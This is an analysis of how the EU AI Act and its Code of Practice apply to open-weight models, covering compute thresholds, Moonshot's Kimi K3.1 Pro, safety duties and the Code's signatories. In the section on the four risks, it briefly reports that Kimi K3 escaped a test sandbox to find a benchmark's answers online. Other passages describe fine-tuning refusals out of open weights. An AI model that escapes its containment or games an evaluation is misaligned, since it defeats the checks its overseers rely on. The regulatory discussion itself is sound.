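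A developer that judged its model by parameter count alone might appoint a representative and write documentation when it didn't have to. It could also make the more expensive mistake of not meeting obligations that do apply, because a dense 50-billion-parameter model passes the training-compute threshold after about 33 trillion tokens. Annex XIII lists the number of parameters as a criterion for designating a model as having systemic risk, but it sets no figure.

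### Estimates for Mistral and the Chinese labs

The table applies the formula to the largest models from Mistral and several Chinese labs. Anyone can count a published model's parameters from its weights. The amount of training data is harder to establish, and the compute used for reinforcement learning is harder still. The token ranges assumed in the table are guesses based on what other developers have used.

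| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated pre-training compute | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP | Likely position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 123 billion (dense) | 8–20 trillion, assumed | 0.6–1.5 × 10^25 | 14 trillion | Either side |
| Mistral Large 3 | About 41 billion | 15–36 trillion, assumed | 4–9 × 10^24 | 41 trillion | Probably below |
| DeepSeek V4, largest version | About 49 billion | About 32 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | 34 trillion | Too close to call |
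| Qwen3-235B | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 5 × 10^24 | 76 trillion | Below |
| GLM-5 | About 40 billion | About 28 trillion | 7 × 10^24 | 42 trillion | Probably below |
| Kimi K3 | About 104 billion | 15–36 trillion, assumed | 0.9–2.2 × 10^25 | 16 trillion | Probably above |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 104 billion | As for K3, plus more reinforcement learning | Higher than K3 | 16 trillion | Very probably above |

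These rough figures cover only pre-training and leave out reinforcement learning and private synthetic data, so the cumulative totals will be higher. The inputs for DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5, a model from the Chinese lab Zhipu, are approximate, and those two rows need checking against the developers' technical reports before anyone relies on them. Qwen3-235B was the largest open model in Alibaba's April 2025 release, and later Qwen models may have used more compute.

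Kimi K3.1 Pro is the model most likely to have passed the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. 问舟 (2026) reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, on the Chinese technology site ITHome, that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active. With that many active parameters, training on 16 trillion tokens is enough to reach the threshold, and DeepSeek used only slightly less data for V3 in 2024. Moonshot would have had to train on unusually little data to stay below the threshold.

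K3's training compute also counts toward K3.1 Pro's total, because under the Guidelines the two are stages of one model. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, and according to Maier, the company said this included substantially more reinforcement learning. Even if K3 had been slightly under the threshold, the later training could have pushed the cumulative total over it and started the two-week period.

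DeepSeek V4 is the hardest model to classify. Its estimated training compute of 9 × 10^24 FLOP is within the 30 per cent tolerance, and a modest amount of reinforcement learning would bring it up to the threshold. DeepSeek must know whether V4 has kept the exemption, or at least have the records to work it out, but outsiders cannot tell.

A model's total size is a poor guide to its training compute. Mistral Large 3 is several times bigger than Large 2, but it probably took less compute per token because only a small part of it is active. Large 2 never qualified for the exemption because its licence is limited to research. The additional duties would still apply if it was above the compute threshold, but since it was released in 2024, Mistral would have until August 2027 to comply.

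### Does compute measure risk?

Compute is useful as a legal trigger because a provider can calculate it before training begins, when no benchmark results exist, and because it is harder to manipulate than a test score. However, the European Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and recent evidence supports this.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published some of that evidence on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He reports that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. He also writes that public estimates of their compute were typically too high, and that better algorithms contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities. In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) cites a clarification on Twitter that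 the FLOP figure includes reinforcement learning.

Outsiders' estimates, including those in the table above, therefore deserve caution. The error is likely to be smaller for open models, because their size is known. Kaplan's ceiling of 10^26 FLOP is ten times the EU's threshold, so his statement does not show that any Claude model falls below the threshold. But if algorithms keep improving, developers will need less and less compute to reach a given level of capability, and at some point a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP will be able to do what worried legislators about the models above the threshold.

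Open models are already close to the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to match earlier scores by proprietary ones. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. In October, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had given the model 55 points. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53.

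K3.1 Pro did less well in Agent Arena, which ranks models using people's real working sessions with AI agents. It came first among open models but thirteenth overall, 问舟 reported. Moonshot could cite that ranking to contest classification, but it would have trouble explaining the Artificial Analysis score, and a lag of three months is weak evidence that a model is not among the most advanced. So Kimi's compute and capability both support classification, and the threshold seems to identify the right model in this case.

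The 10^25 FLOP threshold will work less well as a permanent rule. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models would exceed it by the end of 2028. Many of those would be far from the frontier by then. The research group Epoch AI similarly concluded from its own projections that regulators who rely on compute must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

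Raising the compute threshold would spare ordinary models but miss more of the efficient, highly capable ones, so the two problems need different remedies. To combine them, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute as a first filter to find models that deserve notification and closer examination. The results would then inform which safety measures are appropriate, and regulators would update the threshold and add other metrics.

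The Act follows this advice only in part. A model that passes 10^25 FLOP becomes subject to the full set of duties at once, and the regulator examines it afterwards if the provider asks. This order disadvantages developers of open models, because they lose the exemption before anyone has looked at what the model can do. The order is still defensible, because a regulator who examined the model first might finish after the weights were already public.

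A better measure of capability would help, but the alternatives also have weaknesses. Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed as a basis for limits on frontier development. It reflects improvements in algorithms, which a count of operations does not. However, unlike the EU's cumulative count, it excludes reinforcement learning, the stage that distinguishes K3.1 Pro from K3.

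### Has the threshold changed, and which models are over it?

The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, after the Digital Omnibus. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adjust it by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and to supplement it with benchmarks and indicators. As preparatory work, the European Commission (2025) published six reports by outside experts on how to categorise models, including one on compute thresholds. Its Joint Research Centre organised the reports with the AI Office.

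Article 52(6) also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have published a list, and no designation of an open model has been confirmed.

Moonshot, DeepSeek or another provider could have notified the European Commission of a model without the public hearing of it. The Commission reports that the AI Office has received information from providers of the most advanced models since August 2025 and held technical discussions with them about their compliance.

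Without the list, companies that use open models may not know what documentation they are entitled to. If Kimi K3.1 Pro has systemic risk, a software firm in Milan that builds on it is entitled to documentation from Moonshot. If the model does not, and its licence qualifies for the exemption, the firm is entitled only to what Moonshot has chosen to publish. For now, the firm has to ask Moonshot or calculate the model's training compute itself.

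## What does the Code of Practice ask of a developer who releases weights?

Only the Copyright chapter of the Code matters for an open release that qualifies for the exemption. An open model with systemic risk comes under all three chapters, and the longest, on safety and security, makes no general exception for downloadable models. The developer has to do nearly all the safety work before the upload, because it can't change or recall the copies that other people hold.

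| Chapter | Exempt open model | Open weights, restrictive licence, no systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Does not apply | Applies | Applies |
| Copyright | Applies, with one adjustment | Applies | Applies, with the same adjustment if the licence is free |
| Safety and Security | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies |

Developers that do not sign the Code still have reason to read it, because it may indicate what the Commission will look for in an investigation, as the law firm Paul, Weiss (2025) suggested. Under the Code's objectives, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so signing doesn't guarantee safety from enforcement.

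### Documentation and copyright

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes a Transparency chapter, which combines the Act's two sets of documentation in one Model Documentation Form. Tick boxes beside each entry show who may receive it. For example, the AI Office can ask for training compute to two significant figures, while national authorities can get only the order of magnitude and companies building on the model get neither.

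The form also has an entry for evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a secure hash, which is a short code computed from a file. The code changes if anyone alters the file, so the AI Office could use it to check whether a copy online is the developer's original. Signatories must keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release. They must also publish contact details and normally answer further questions from downstream companies within 14 days.

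A developer can skip the form for an exempt open release, but needs to complete all of it for an open model with systemic risk, including the parts on data and energy use that model cards often leave out.

Under the Copyright chapter, the developer must set out its copyright policy in a single document, and the Code encourages it to publish a summary. Its web crawlers must follow robots.txt, the file that states what crawlers may collect from a website. They must not get around paywalls and must skip sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers. The developer must also give rightsholders a contact point and a way to complain.

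The adjustment for free licences concerns what users do with the model. Other developers must prohibit copyright-infringing uses in their terms, but a developer using a free and open-source licence need only alert users to the prohibition in the documentation, where a sentence in the model card should be enough. Communia (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, points out that such developers could not put a contractual ban into a free licence anyway.

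Open releases get no such relief from the other half of the measure, which requires "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against outputs that reproduce protected training content. A hosted service can compare each answer with known texts and block matches, but someone running a downloaded model can leave that filter out. The developer therefore has to reduce memorisation during training, for instance by removing repeated copies of the same book from the data.

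### The safety framework

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs explain that they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these duties, and they urge the Commission to keep the scope that narrow. A small open lab that passes the compute threshold faces rules meant for companies like OpenAI and Google, although small and medium-sized firms may give less detail in their reports.

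The developer first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a general plan for managing the risks of its models. It describes:

- when the developer will run lighter tests during development and after release;
- the levels of capability at which it will add safeguards, and what those safeguards are;
- when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest level any of its models has reached;
- whether governments or other outsiders have a say in its decision to proceed;
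- who in the company answers for systemic risk.

The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model and at least two weeks before placing it on the market. It must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

The last item on the list has its own commitment, which divides responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Companies are presumed to comply if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets these rules and provides a checklist. A lab that publishes weights most needs this executive to be able to delay an upload, because the lab will have no chance to intervene afterwards.

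### The four risks every developer must consider

Signatories must look for any systemic risk to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Four risks are compulsory for every model:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
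- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by finding software vulnerabilities and writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of them.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm might come about. An appendix lists factors that can contribute, including "release and distribution strategies" and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails", so a developer planning to publish weights has to account for that plan from the start. In a cyber scenario for a hosted model, an attacker might have to use deceptive prompts to get past the model's refusals, while the developer can see the account and close it. If the model is open, the attacker can download the weights, train away the refusals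 and run as many copies as the hardware allows, without the developer being able to see it.

Under the Code, publishing weights does not by itself count as a loss of control, because whoever runs a copy can still switch it off. But the developer can no longer switch off every copy, so evidence of unexpected behaviour matters more. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 had escaped a test sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, to look for a benchmark's answers online. An assessment of K3.1 Pro under the Code would have to consider that episode, because Moonshot built it from K3.

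### Testing what an attacker could do

The developer must then evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods and try to draw out its full abilities, including by fine-tuning it and giving it tools. The testers must at least match what the people in the developer's misuse scenarios could do. For example, if a criminal group could afford to fine-tune the model for a week, the testers should do the same. The chapter suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations.

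Testers also need access to the version with the fewest safety measures, such as a "helpful-only" model that has not been trained to refuse requests. Testing this version shows what might happen if a hosted model's safeguards failed, but for an open model it comes closer to predicting ordinary misuse, because removing the refusals takes only further training. The glossary likewise counts versions with limited or no safeguards as part of the model when a developer assesses systemic risk.

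Recent tests of Chinese open models show why developers should not rely much on refusals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI in which Zhipu's GLM-5.2, with no safeguards removed, refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks.

TechInformed reported similar findings by government evaluators on Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. But K3 failed to run code of its choosing in any of 41 tasks involving V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, while the most capable comparison models succeeded in an average of 20. K3's lack of skill, rather than its safety training, limited the danger to Chrome, and that limit will weaken as later models become more skilled.

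### Deciding whether to release

The developer then decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also allow a safety margin in case tests understate the model's abilities, the model improves after the assessment, or people get around the safeguards. It may go ahead only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

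Otherwise, it must take measures such as keeping the model off the market, restricting access through the licence, withdrawing it or recalling it. Of these, only keeping the weights unpublished works reliably for an open model. Deleting a repository page stops the developer's own distribution but not anyone else's, and a stricter licence on the next upload doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded.

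The same measure covers risks that are acceptable today but will foreseeably soon become unacceptable. A company can tighten the filters on a hosted model when that happens, but before releasing weights it has to anticipate better software for running AI agents and cheaper fine-tuning, and leave enough margin for both. The Code gives no formula for the margin, but on any sensible reading it should be wider for an open model than for a hosted one with the same abilities.

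### Which safeguards survive a download

Under Measure 5.1, safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and fine-tuning attacks are one of the two examples of such pressure. The developer must choose safeguards "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". The Code lists several possible safeguards, and they fare very differently once the weights are public:

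| Safeguard | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | Remains in effect, though further training may teach the model what it missed |
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | Is still in the file, but fine-tuning can remove it |
| Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs | Works only if the person running the copy installs it |
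| Limiting access to vetted users, or holding back the weights at first | Ends when the developer publishes |
| Giving other companies safety tools | Helps careful users; attackers can ignore it |

The first safeguard is the most durable but also the hardest to apply precisely, because much of what helps an attacker find a flaw in a program also helps an engineer fix it. One of the chapter's recitals acknowledges this problem and encourages developers to find targeted methods that reduce a danger without removing useful abilities.

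If fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, a developer cannot rely on them to reduce an unacceptable risk to an acceptable level. In practice, an open release satisfies the chapter only if the risk would be acceptable without the refusals. The Code does not state this as a rule, but it is hard to see how else a developer could meet both the robustness and the testing requirements.

### When the duty to protect the weights ends

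Signatories must protect a model's weights against theft, leaks and insiders. Their defences should at least withstand a private group of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The measures include an inventory of every device that stores the weights, strong encryption and background checks on staff with access.

This commitment applies to a model only "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". A model is exempt from the start if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose parameters anyone can already download.

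A developer that plans to release its weights therefore still has to protect them during training and testing. Otherwise a thief could release them before the developer had finished assessing the model or adding safeguards. The duty ends when the developer publishes the weights, so announcing a future release doesn't end it sooner.

The other limit means that one lab's open release can reduce another lab's duties. When Moonshot publishes a very capable model, a European company with a weaker hosted model no longer has to apply the Code's security measures to that model. This makes sense because a thief would gain nothing by stealing a model worse than one that is free to download. But the text does not explain how to compare models that are good at different things. A model could be worse than Kimi K3.1 Pro at almost everything and still be better at designing pathogens. The cautious reading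 is that, to be exempt, a model must be inferior in every capability that bears on systemic risk, and Samwald and colleagues do instruct signatories to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose.

### The Model Report and outside evaluators

The developer must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions they would no longer be. It contains the evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The most important part for an open model is the comparison between the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities.

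The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release. It can let a developer acting in good faith deliver the full version up to 15 business days late, if the developer immediately sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. The delay is fairly harmless for a hosted model, because the developer can still act on whatever the Office finds, but people could be downloading an open model's weights for three weeks before the Office sees the evaluations. The chapter treats both cases the same, though the Office could refuse the extension if it doubted the developer's good faith.

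Many labs open an API first and publish the weights later. Since the Act counts only the first release as placing the model on the market, the report is due at the API launch. A report that relied on the API's filters and account checks would be out of date the day the weights were published. The Code requires an update when something materially undermines the report's justification, and if the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish a new assessment before releasing it. Because the chapter treats the release strategy as a source of risk, a developer would have only a weak argument that posting the same weights doesn't change the model. A sensible developer would cover both stages in the first report.

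Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. The main exception is when the developer has tried and failed to find any, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days. The developer must then count the missing evaluation as additional uncertainty.

Open weights make outside testing much easier after release, because researchers can examine the model without asking permission. But this cannot replace evaluation before release, because a researcher who finds a serious danger in a downloaded model can no longer keep the model from anyone else. Government evaluators tested a hosted version of Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights, which shows that testing before release is feasible.

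### The shortcut for "similarly safe or safer" models

A developer can skip some of this work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already passed. It then needs no outside evaluators, and it does not have to give researchers free access for monitoring or publish a summary of the report. If the comparison holds for every systemic risk identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates that the Code otherwise requires for a company's best models.

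The developer compares its model with a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions. First, the reference model must either have reached the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office. Second, the developer must know enough about it. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds for thinking its risks unacceptable.

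The new model must then satisfy three tests for the risk in question:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
3. No known difference between the two, for instance in their safeguards, would materially increase the risk.

By definition, a developer knows enough about its own earlier models. For another company's model, it needs everything required for a full risk assessment, including the parameters. Open weights provide the parameters, but a download with only a model card that gives little detail would probably not provide the rest.

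The tests also make it difficult to justify an open release by comparing it to a hosted model with the same scores. The hosted model has safeguards that the open one lacks, such as filters and monitoring, and use of a private copy is a materially different scenario. An older open model is a better reference, provided the new one is no more capable.

If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped. If those steps reveal a problem, a developer that hosts its model can fix the only version in use, but one that has released the weights cannot fix the copies already in circulation. The shortcut is therefore riskier for open releases, even when they qualify for it.

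### Monitoring and incidents after release

The developer must keep gathering information about the model after release. The Code suggests methods such as user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws, privacy-preserving logs, and searches of public forums, software repositories and known malware. A developer that offers both a hosted and an open version can log only the hosted one, which serious attackers are least likely to use. For information about how the open version is used, it depends on what people report or post publicly.

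The developer must also give selected independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. A public download counts as access, so a developer that releases weights may already meet the requirement for the most capable version. It must still arrange controlled access to any less restricted version it has kept private.

Samwald and colleagues define monitoring as lasting until the model's "retirement" from being made available on the market. A hosted model is retired on the day its developer turns it off. With an open model, other people may keep offering the file long after the developer has removed it, and the definition does not settle whether the duty to monitor continues. A developer could reasonably treat its own removal of the file as the end of that duty, even though the risk would continue.

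Serious incidents have short deadlines, which run from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

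The developer must also report an incident if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that the model was a cause. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

Suppose a criminal group uses a private copy of an open model to hack a Spanish hospital. The developer has no user account to inspect and may first hear of the attack from a newspaper. It must check sources such as press and police reports, so it can't avoid the reporting deadline by ignoring the news. But the final report should analyse the causes, including the inputs the attackers used, which are on the attackers' computers. Under the Code, developers need only give this information "to the best of their knowledge", so they can comply, but the AI Office gets a much less detailed report than it would about a hosted model.

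### A risk the developer cannot take back

These difficulties all arise because the Code describes risk management as a cycle in which the developer releases a model, watches what happens, corrects mistakes and assesses the model again. A developer that publishes the weights can no longer carry out most of that cycle. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as The Decoder reported, but it also recognises the benefits of open weights, including private use, lower costs and independence from a provider that might change or shut down the model.

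Supporters of open release can reply that the Code already takes this into account. It requires developers to choose safeguards that suit the way they distribute a model, so an open developer does not have to imitate a hosted service. The developer can filter the training data, delay releasing the weights or release a less capable version. It can also argue that the model will help defenders more than attackers, since the "offence-defence balance" is one of the factors the Code lists. Moonshot makes a version of this argument. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the company believes open weights can help more organisations inspect and secure their software, including neglected older systems.

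The reply is right about the text. The Code therefore does not ban open releases of very capable models, and much depends on whether the safeguards available to an open developer work well enough. The best recent example is Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Did Moonshot's filtering do enough?

Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in its apps and API in October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Before doing so, it removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from the tasks used for reinforcement learning, but kept general coding skills. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

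To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the model with a similar version trained without these cuts. The test was to find and exploit real software flaws in a controlled environment. Constantin gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 per cent to 19 per cent in the released version. But it removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, the model's predecessor, and the released version still solved well over twice as many tasks as K3. General coding skill seems to bring considerable hacking skill, even without specific training.

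This safeguard is close to what the Code recommends. Moonshot acted before publishing the weights and chose the measure most likely to keep working after people download them. It also offered the model through its own services first, but for less than two weeks, which left little time to learn much. The comparison does not show how easily someone could restore the missing skill by fine-tuning the released weights on public examples of exploits, and the Code requires developers to test safeguards against that kind of attack.

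Moonshot's aim is harder to defend as a standard for acceptable risk. If "absolute frontier" means the best models of any kind, the standard is weak, because open models usually trail the best closed ones and nearly all would pass without filtering. If it means the best downloadable model, the filtering made a difference. The unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's open model on this test, and the released version did not.

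Even on that stricter reading, the argument is only that others have already released something as dangerous. The Code accepts such comparisons only with a safe reference model. K3 cannot serve as one for cyber offence, because K3.1 Pro is so much better at it. V4.1-Flash has a higher score, but it came out after July 2025, so it would qualify only if DeepSeek had completed the full assessment and sent its report to the AI Office. Requiring a safe reference model is sensible, because otherwise the least careful lab could set the standard for everyone else.

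Moonshot would therefore still need to define capability tiers, show why the risk at 81 per cent is acceptable in itself, and bring in outside evaluators before the launch. Maier called the company's account unusually frank but noted that nobody outside it could check the figures until the weights came out. Moonshot is not among the signatories on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, so it has not committed to these steps. If K3.1 Pro has systemic risk, though, Moonshot must satisfy Article 55 in some other adequate way.

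Under the Code, Moonshot would have to keep protecting the unfiltered version after publishing the filtered one, because the unfiltered version's weights are private and it scores higher than the open DeepSeek model. Moonshot would probably also have to let selected evaluators test the unfiltered version under controlled conditions, because it seems to be the version with the fewest safeguards against cyber misuse.

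### What is at stake in a lag of months

Open models are further behind closed ones in cyber capability than in general capability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry wrote for Epoch AI in October 2026, compared models on an index of cyber capability. The best open model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In Raschka's comparison of general capability, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind. The two figures come from different tests. Barry's estimate also predates K3.1 Pro, so the gap in cyber capability may have narrowed since.

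The gap between open-weight and closed models had already been narrowing. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

A lag of about half a year gives defenders roughly that long to prepare. During that time, attackers who want the newest abilities generally have to use a company's servers, where the company can monitor them. After that, they can run a comparable model themselves.

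Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*. Firefox's developers sometimes publish the code that fixes a security flaw before users receive the update, and anyone who studies the fix can work out the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Each exploit needed only one click from the victim.

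People who had defended open models are reconsidering. After a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, published the essay *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He thought the cyber risks of AI had begun to materialise. But he also saw more people and resources going into patching software, and he took the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working.

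The lag gives an open developer evidence it can use to follow the Code. By the time its model reaches a given level of hacking skill, closed models have usually been at that level for months, and there is evidence of what attackers did with them and how quickly defenders adapted. Developers following the Code must already gather information about comparable models and past incidents. If the lag shrinks to a few weeks, open developers will have to decide whether to make an irreversible release with almost none of that evidence.

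## Which European and Chinese developers signed the Code?

Mistral and six other European developers that publish weights have signed the Code. No Chinese developer is on the Commission's list of signatories. None of the main Chinese labs appears to have said publicly why, so most explanations are guesses.

### How the list shrank

On 9 September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 full signatories. Nine are North American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Cohere, ServiceNow and WRITER. Seven are the European developers in the table below, and the other five are Bria AI, Dweve, Fastweb, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

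The list used to be longer. The first version, in August 2025, had 26 names, according to Kroet's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA then joined, which brought the total on the European Commission page to 28. An email newsletter on EU digital rules, *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), gave a count of 29 on 3 February, probably because it included xAI.

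By 1 August 2026, the day before its enforcement powers began, the European Commission listed 21 signatories on its page. AI Studio Delta had been added since the first list, and eight others were no longer there: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, Virtuo Turing and re-inventa (apparently the company that the first list called Re-AuditIA). None of the eight is a well-known model developer.

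The Commission does not explain the change on its page, but two explanations would fit the timing. Signatories can withdraw at any time, and some small firms may have done so before enforcement started. Or the AI Office may have removed companies that do not develop general-purpose models, since the Code is open only to providers and potential future providers.

The list may also be incomplete, because the European Commission says it publishes only the names of signatories that agree to be named. A Chinese lab could therefore have signed without appearing on the list, although it would be odd to sign and give up the public credit.

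### European signatories that publish weights

The Commission's list of signatories names companies but not their countries or models. The table adds both for the European signatories best known for open weights. Developers sometimes change licence terms between versions, so anyone relying on a licence should check the model's repository page.

| Developer | Country | Main open model | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
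| Mistral AI | France | Mistral Large 3 | Apache 2.0 |
| Pleias | France | Pleias-3B | Apache 2.0 |
| LINAGORA | France | Lucie-7B | Apache 2.0 |
| Aleph Alpha | Germany | Pharia-1-LLM-7B | Non-commercial research and education only |
| Black Forest Labs | Germany | FLUX.2 dev, an image model | Non-commercial |
| Almawave | Italy | Velvet-14B | Apache 2.0 |
| Domyn | Italy | Italia 9B, released under the company's former name, iGenius | MIT |

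The licences of Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs fail the test for the open-source exemption, so the Transparency and Copyright chapters are both relevant to these companies. Black Forest Labs also publishes smaller image models under Apache 2.0, and those models pass the test.

Apart from Mistral Large 3, these are small models, and some may fall below 10^23 FLOP of training compute, the Commission's rule of thumb for a general-purpose model. A model with 3 billion parameters reaches that level only after training on about 5.6 trillion tokens. Pleias's corpus of openly licensed and public-domain text contains about 2 trillion tokens, so it would need to train on all of it nearly three times. Pleias may therefore have signed a code for duties that don't yet apply to it. Following the Copyright chapter also takes it little effort, because it already avoids the material that causes most disputes.

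Several notable European developers are absent:

- The Swiss AI Initiative, led by the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, publishes the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model. Being outside the EU does not put it beyond the Act's reach.
- The Barcelona Supercomputing Center publishes models for Spanish and the country's other languages.
- Stability AI in London publishes the Stable Diffusion image models.
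- Multiverse Computing in Spain compresses other developers' models and publishes some of the results.

The two public research groups, unlike Stability AI and Multiverse, can argue that they do not release models in the course of a commercial activity. However, Multiverse may not count as the provider of a model it has only compressed.

### What a signature brings

According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they keep to the Code, so the AI Office starts from a known list of measures instead of asking each company to justify its own. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, adds that adherence may be a mitigating factor in fines, though the Commission has not promised a reduction.

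The European Commission also promised early signatories a year of leniency from 2 August 2025. If they did not carry out every commitment immediately after signing, the Commission would treat them as acting in good faith and not reproach them for violating the Act. A lab that signs now can't rely on that promise.

A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but has to do more to prove that it meets them. The European Commission expects it to:

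- report the measures it has taken to the AI Office;
- explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance with a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's measures;
- answer what may be a larger number of requests for information, including about changes to the model after release;
- deal with more requests for access so that the AI Office can evaluate the model.

Even companies that reject the Code would find it hard to ignore, because the suggested gap analysis would require them to compare their own measures with the Code's and explain each difference.

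The last item is less of a burden for an open-weight developer because the AI Office can download the published weights and test them without asking. It would still need the developer's help to learn what was in the training data, how much compute the training took, or how an unreleased version behaves.

Companies can opt out of individual chapters of the Code, as xAI did, and lose the benefits only for the chapters they skip. A developer whose models all qualify for the open-source exemption could sign only the copyright chapter. Providers without a systemic-risk model can also voluntarily sign the Safety and Security chapter if they specify which models they will apply it to.

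Some of the largest signatories joined with reservations. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google hoped the Code would give Europeans access to "secure, first-rate AI tools" but remained worried that the Act and the Code would slow development. TechInformed quoted its specific complaints about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. Microsoft wanted to build trust in its models and thought the Act needed simplifying. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

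### The Signatory Taskforce

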